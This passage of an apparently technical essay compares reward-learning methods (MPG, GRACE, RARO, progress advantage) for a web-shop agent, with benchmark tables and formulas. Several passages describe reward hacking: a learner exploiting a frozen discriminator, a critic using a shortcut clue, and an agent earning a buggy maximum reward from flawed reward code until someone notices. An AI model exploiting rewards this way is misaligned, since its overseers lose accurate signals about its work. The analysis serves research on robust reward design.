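The target demonstrations were few, but training still used a lot of data. The robot-arm tasks used 2,000 demonstrations of ten related tasks, and the other two used 600 each. The learner also practised for millions of steps. It started as a policy cloned from the target demonstrations and kept a cloning term in its training, as most of the other methods did.

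The ablations support the assumption about related tasks. When Liu and Zhang removed the related demonstrations, success in most environments fell to about what the distance term achieved alone. Using both parts worked better than using either one alone. On block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight did not.

Retraining the discriminator also mattered. Another method in the comparison used a similar multi-task discriminator but froze it before the learner started practising. It averaged 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the learner exploiting the frozen reward. They also say MPG's own reward can't train a new policy from scratch.

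For the shop, related recordings could fill some gaps. If one session in 20 expires, 600 recordings of exchanges, cancellations and warranty claims would contain about 30 examples of an employee signing in again. But MPG's labels partly waste these examples, because signing in counts as a positive when the training pair comes from one task and as a negative when it comes from two. If experts on every task and the learner all sign in again equally often, a discriminator that ignores the task would ideally give signing in a score of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a step that belongs to only one task. A discriminator that uses the task could score signing in during a return near 0, because no recorded return contains it.

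### Assuming that the reward is a short program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as Python code. The search works as follows:

1. The language model reads some expert trajectories and some from a random agent, and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. A program scores each function with AIRL's loss, which favours high rewards on expert states and low rewards on the others.
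3. The language model gets the code of a good function, along with states that it scores badly, and writes a corrected version. The best versions survive to the next round.
4. If needed, an agent trains on the best function, its states join the negative examples, and the search continues.

Sapora and colleagues used step 4 only for simulated robots. The method assumes that a short program can express the goal and that the language model can guess which program people had in mind.

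The first test was on BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight negative trajectories per level, accuracy on held-out data was 59% with one expert trajectory, 70% with two, 81% with four and 100% with eight. Three expert trajectories would therefore probably leave a fair number of errors even in this simple world.

They then trained agents on the rewards. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per level and GAIL had 2,000.

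| Level | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Sort two balls into rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On 16 of the 17 public levels, GRACE came within two percentage points of the true reward or beat it. It can beat the true reward because its program may also give partial credit for getting closer to the goal. The comparison with GAIL is imperfect because GAIL's discriminator took images as input, while GRACE's program read exact codes for each object and colour.

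Sapora and colleagues invented the last three levels in case the language model had seen the public ones in training. Two were too hard even with the true reward, so only the matching-door level is very informative. There, agents succeeded less than half as often with GRACE's reward as with the true reward, although GRACE's code had classified the held-out states correctly. This makes me cautious about the 100% accuracy figure. The negative examples came from a random agent, which makes few of the plausible mistakes that a trained agent makes.

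The phone experiment is weaker evidence. The rewards came from 12 human recordings of setting a timer and 8 each of starting and pausing a stopwatch, with 20% held out for testing. The negatives were about 800 trajectories from other apps, such as the calculator, so recognising the Clock app would be enough to tell most of them from the human recordings. Agents then trained on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. Their average success stayed between about 68% and 72% with either GRACE's reward or the true one. Success improved so little that the test can't show much about the quality of the reward.

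### What a reviewer can find in the code

A reviewer can read GRACE's rewards and try them on cases that no recording contains. Sapora and colleagues print the timer reward in full. It gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering correct digits, and 100 once all the digits match. According to a comment in the code, matching digits count as success even before the timer starts, which is correct only if the user wants the time entered without the timer running.

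Further reading of the code reveals bugs. If the request is for "half an hour", the code finds no number and sets the goal to 60 seconds. If the screen shows "1 hour 5 minutes 20 seconds", the code ignores the hour and gives full reward for a request of 5 minutes 20 seconds. A neural discriminator could make similar mistakes, but nobody could find them by reading its weights.

Comments in the code can mislead, however. In the printed reward for the one-legged hopping robot, one comment describes a bonus for negative values of two measurements, but the code subtracts 2.5 for each unit below zero, more than it subtracts for each unit above. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot still scored 2,143, against 2,212 with the true reward, so their scores wouldn't have exposed the error.

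On an unseen screen, the most important line of a reward's code is often the one that runs when nothing matches. An early BabyAI reward gave 100 points when the target object was no longer visible, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. The search later replaced this with a check that the object is directly in front of the agent. In the shop, a similar rule might treat a return as complete once the kettle disappears from the list of returnable items. That rule would give full marks to the expired-session page, which lists no items.

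Reward code can also leave out part of the goal. For the level with two balls, GRACE sometimes produced a reward for picking both up and putting them down anywhere. In the shop, the equivalent is a reward for reaching any confirmation page, whichever kettle the agent returned. Sapora and colleagues say a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone first has to think of one or see the agent make the mistake.

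### Assuming that a language model can judge the difference

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use a language model as the discriminator, or critic. Their method, RARO, shows the critic the expert's answer and the learner's answer to the same question. The critic reasons in writing, then picks one answer or declares a tie. It can draw on what it learned in pretraining, so it may recognise a correct answer that looks nothing like the expert's. This assumes that the pretrained knowledge covers the task and is not lost during training.

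The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for calling a tie, so it should call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. The learner earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 if the critic calls a tie.

The option to call a tie matters when the learner's solution is correct but differs from the expert's. In Countdown, one of the test tasks, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. If the expert and the learner find different correct expressions, a competent critic can check both and call a tie. A reward based on matching the expert's text would mark the learner's answer wrong.

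| Task and model size | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

The poetry figures measure how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one. On DeepMath, a collection of varied maths problems, RARO with the larger model recovered only about half of the verifier's advantage over the best alternative, and it recovered less with the smaller model.

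Cai and colleagues needed several measures to keep training stable. They removed each one in turn from the smaller DeepMath run:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for critic and learner | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason first | 35.9% |
| No store of earlier answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the smaller drops could be chance. The training curves make the larger drops more convincing. Without written reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, which gave the learner no training signal. Without the store of earlier answers, the learner cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer recognised, and training eventually collapsed. Even the full method oscillated on poetry.

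Cai and colleagues tested RARO only on questions with a single written answer, not on agents that act over many steps. They also had plenty of demonstrations: about 131,000 for Countdown, 103,000 for DeepMath and 40,000 for poetry. Like R-AIRL, RARO needs an expert answer to every training question.

A trained critic can still compare two of the learner's own attempts when no expert answer exists. Cai and colleagues ran knockout tournaments between 16 answers to each DeepMath question, which raised the larger model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The shop could use a critic in the same way to choose between attempts at new requests.

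### Assuming that earlier training already taught the right preferences

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no demonstrations of the task. Companies usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, which makes some actions more likely and others less likely. Oh and colleagues use those changes in likelihood as scores for an agent's steps.

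The reasoning extends the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, here π*, from a single choice to a sequence:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Oh and colleagues call the difference between Q and the state's value V the progress advantage. It measures how much better an action is than what would normally be expected of the model from that state. The result still holds when a website responds unpredictably, because Q averages over the possible responses.

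Suppose the finished model clicks "Sign in" on the expired-session page with probability 0.9, and the reference model does so with probability 0.3. With β = 1, the click scores ln 3 = 1.10. If the two models give up with probabilities 0.02 and 0.2 respectively, giving up scores ln 0.1 = −2.30.

These scores reflect whatever reward the company used, which contained no information about this shop. They also rest on the assumption that training reached the best policy for that reward. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check this.

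They tested the score by having a model attempt each task eight times and picking the attempt with the best score. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Benchmark | Average attempt | One attempt without random sampling | Picked by progress advantage | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls over several turns) | 38.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| WebShop | 26.4% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
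| AgentDojo (general tool use) | 89.0% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 64.8% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |

The score was useful on WebShop and the airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, running the model once without random sampling did as well or better, with an eighth of the compute.

It could also predict whether an attempt had succeeded. Across four models, it ranked a successful airline attempt above a failed one 72% to 87% of the time, though each model had only 50 attempts. On retail tasks, which are closer to the shop's, it did so 66% to 72% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to judge the same retail attempts, reached 85% to 90% for three of the four models.

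These results are somewhat inflated because Oh and colleagues chose how to combine the token scores separately for each application, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the other methods. The results also depend on the reference model. They trained a small agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so that they knew the exact reference. With that reference, using the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle yielded a successful one on all 64 puzzles. With a related base model as a stand-in, it did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random pick. Companies rarely release the exact reference, so most users would need a stand-in.

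Oh and colleagues used the score to choose and monitor attempts, not to train an agent. Training the same model on it would achieve nothing in the ideal case. With the same reference and penalty, the objective at each step becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and its maximum is π*, the model the shop started with. Training a different model on the score would mostly teach it to imitate π*.

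### The expired session and the shorter route

None of the four papers tests situations (a) and (b) from the shop, so the table gives predictions based on how each method works.

| Method | Assumption | Signing in again after the session expires | Taking the shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPG | Related tasks share structure | Rewarded by the distance term once practice has shown that it leads back | No penalty from the distance term once the learner reaches the return form; the discriminator may still score the link low |
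| GRACE | A short program captures the goal | Usually 0 for the sign-in steps, then full marks for the return | Full marks, minus any credit for the pages it skips |
| RARO | The critic's general knowledge covers the task | A tie, if the critic sees that signing in was necessary | A tie, or a win if the critic values speed |
| Progress advantage | Earlier training taught suitable preferences | Probably positive, because expired sessions are common on the web | Probably positive, because the link's text matches the request |

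All four have a reasonable chance of handling both situations better than a discriminator trained on three recordings alone. GRACE looks strongest on the shorter route, because code that checks the result works much like an outcome verifier. Under the timer reward, an agent that skipped the partial credit would lose less than 1 point out of 100. Progress advantage looks strongest on the expired session, which calls for general knowledge of websites. Neither progress advantage nor the employee's recordings can show whether she had a reason to avoid the link.

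Adversarial training can erode this advantage. If only the learner's attempts ever contain an expired session, that page always identifies an attempt as the learner's. RARO's critic then gets more reward for using this shortcut than for fairly calling a tie. Written answers to maths questions contain fewer such clues than a long series of web pages. MPG also labels the learner's sign-in steps 0 because only the learner's attempts contain an expired session, and GRACE would do the same if the shop added the agent's own states as negatives.

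Leaving out the learner's steps protects good recoveries, but it also removes the correction that retraining provides. If GRACE's code gives the maximum reward for an expired session, an agent trained on it can keep earning that reward until someone notices the error by reading the code or watching the agent.
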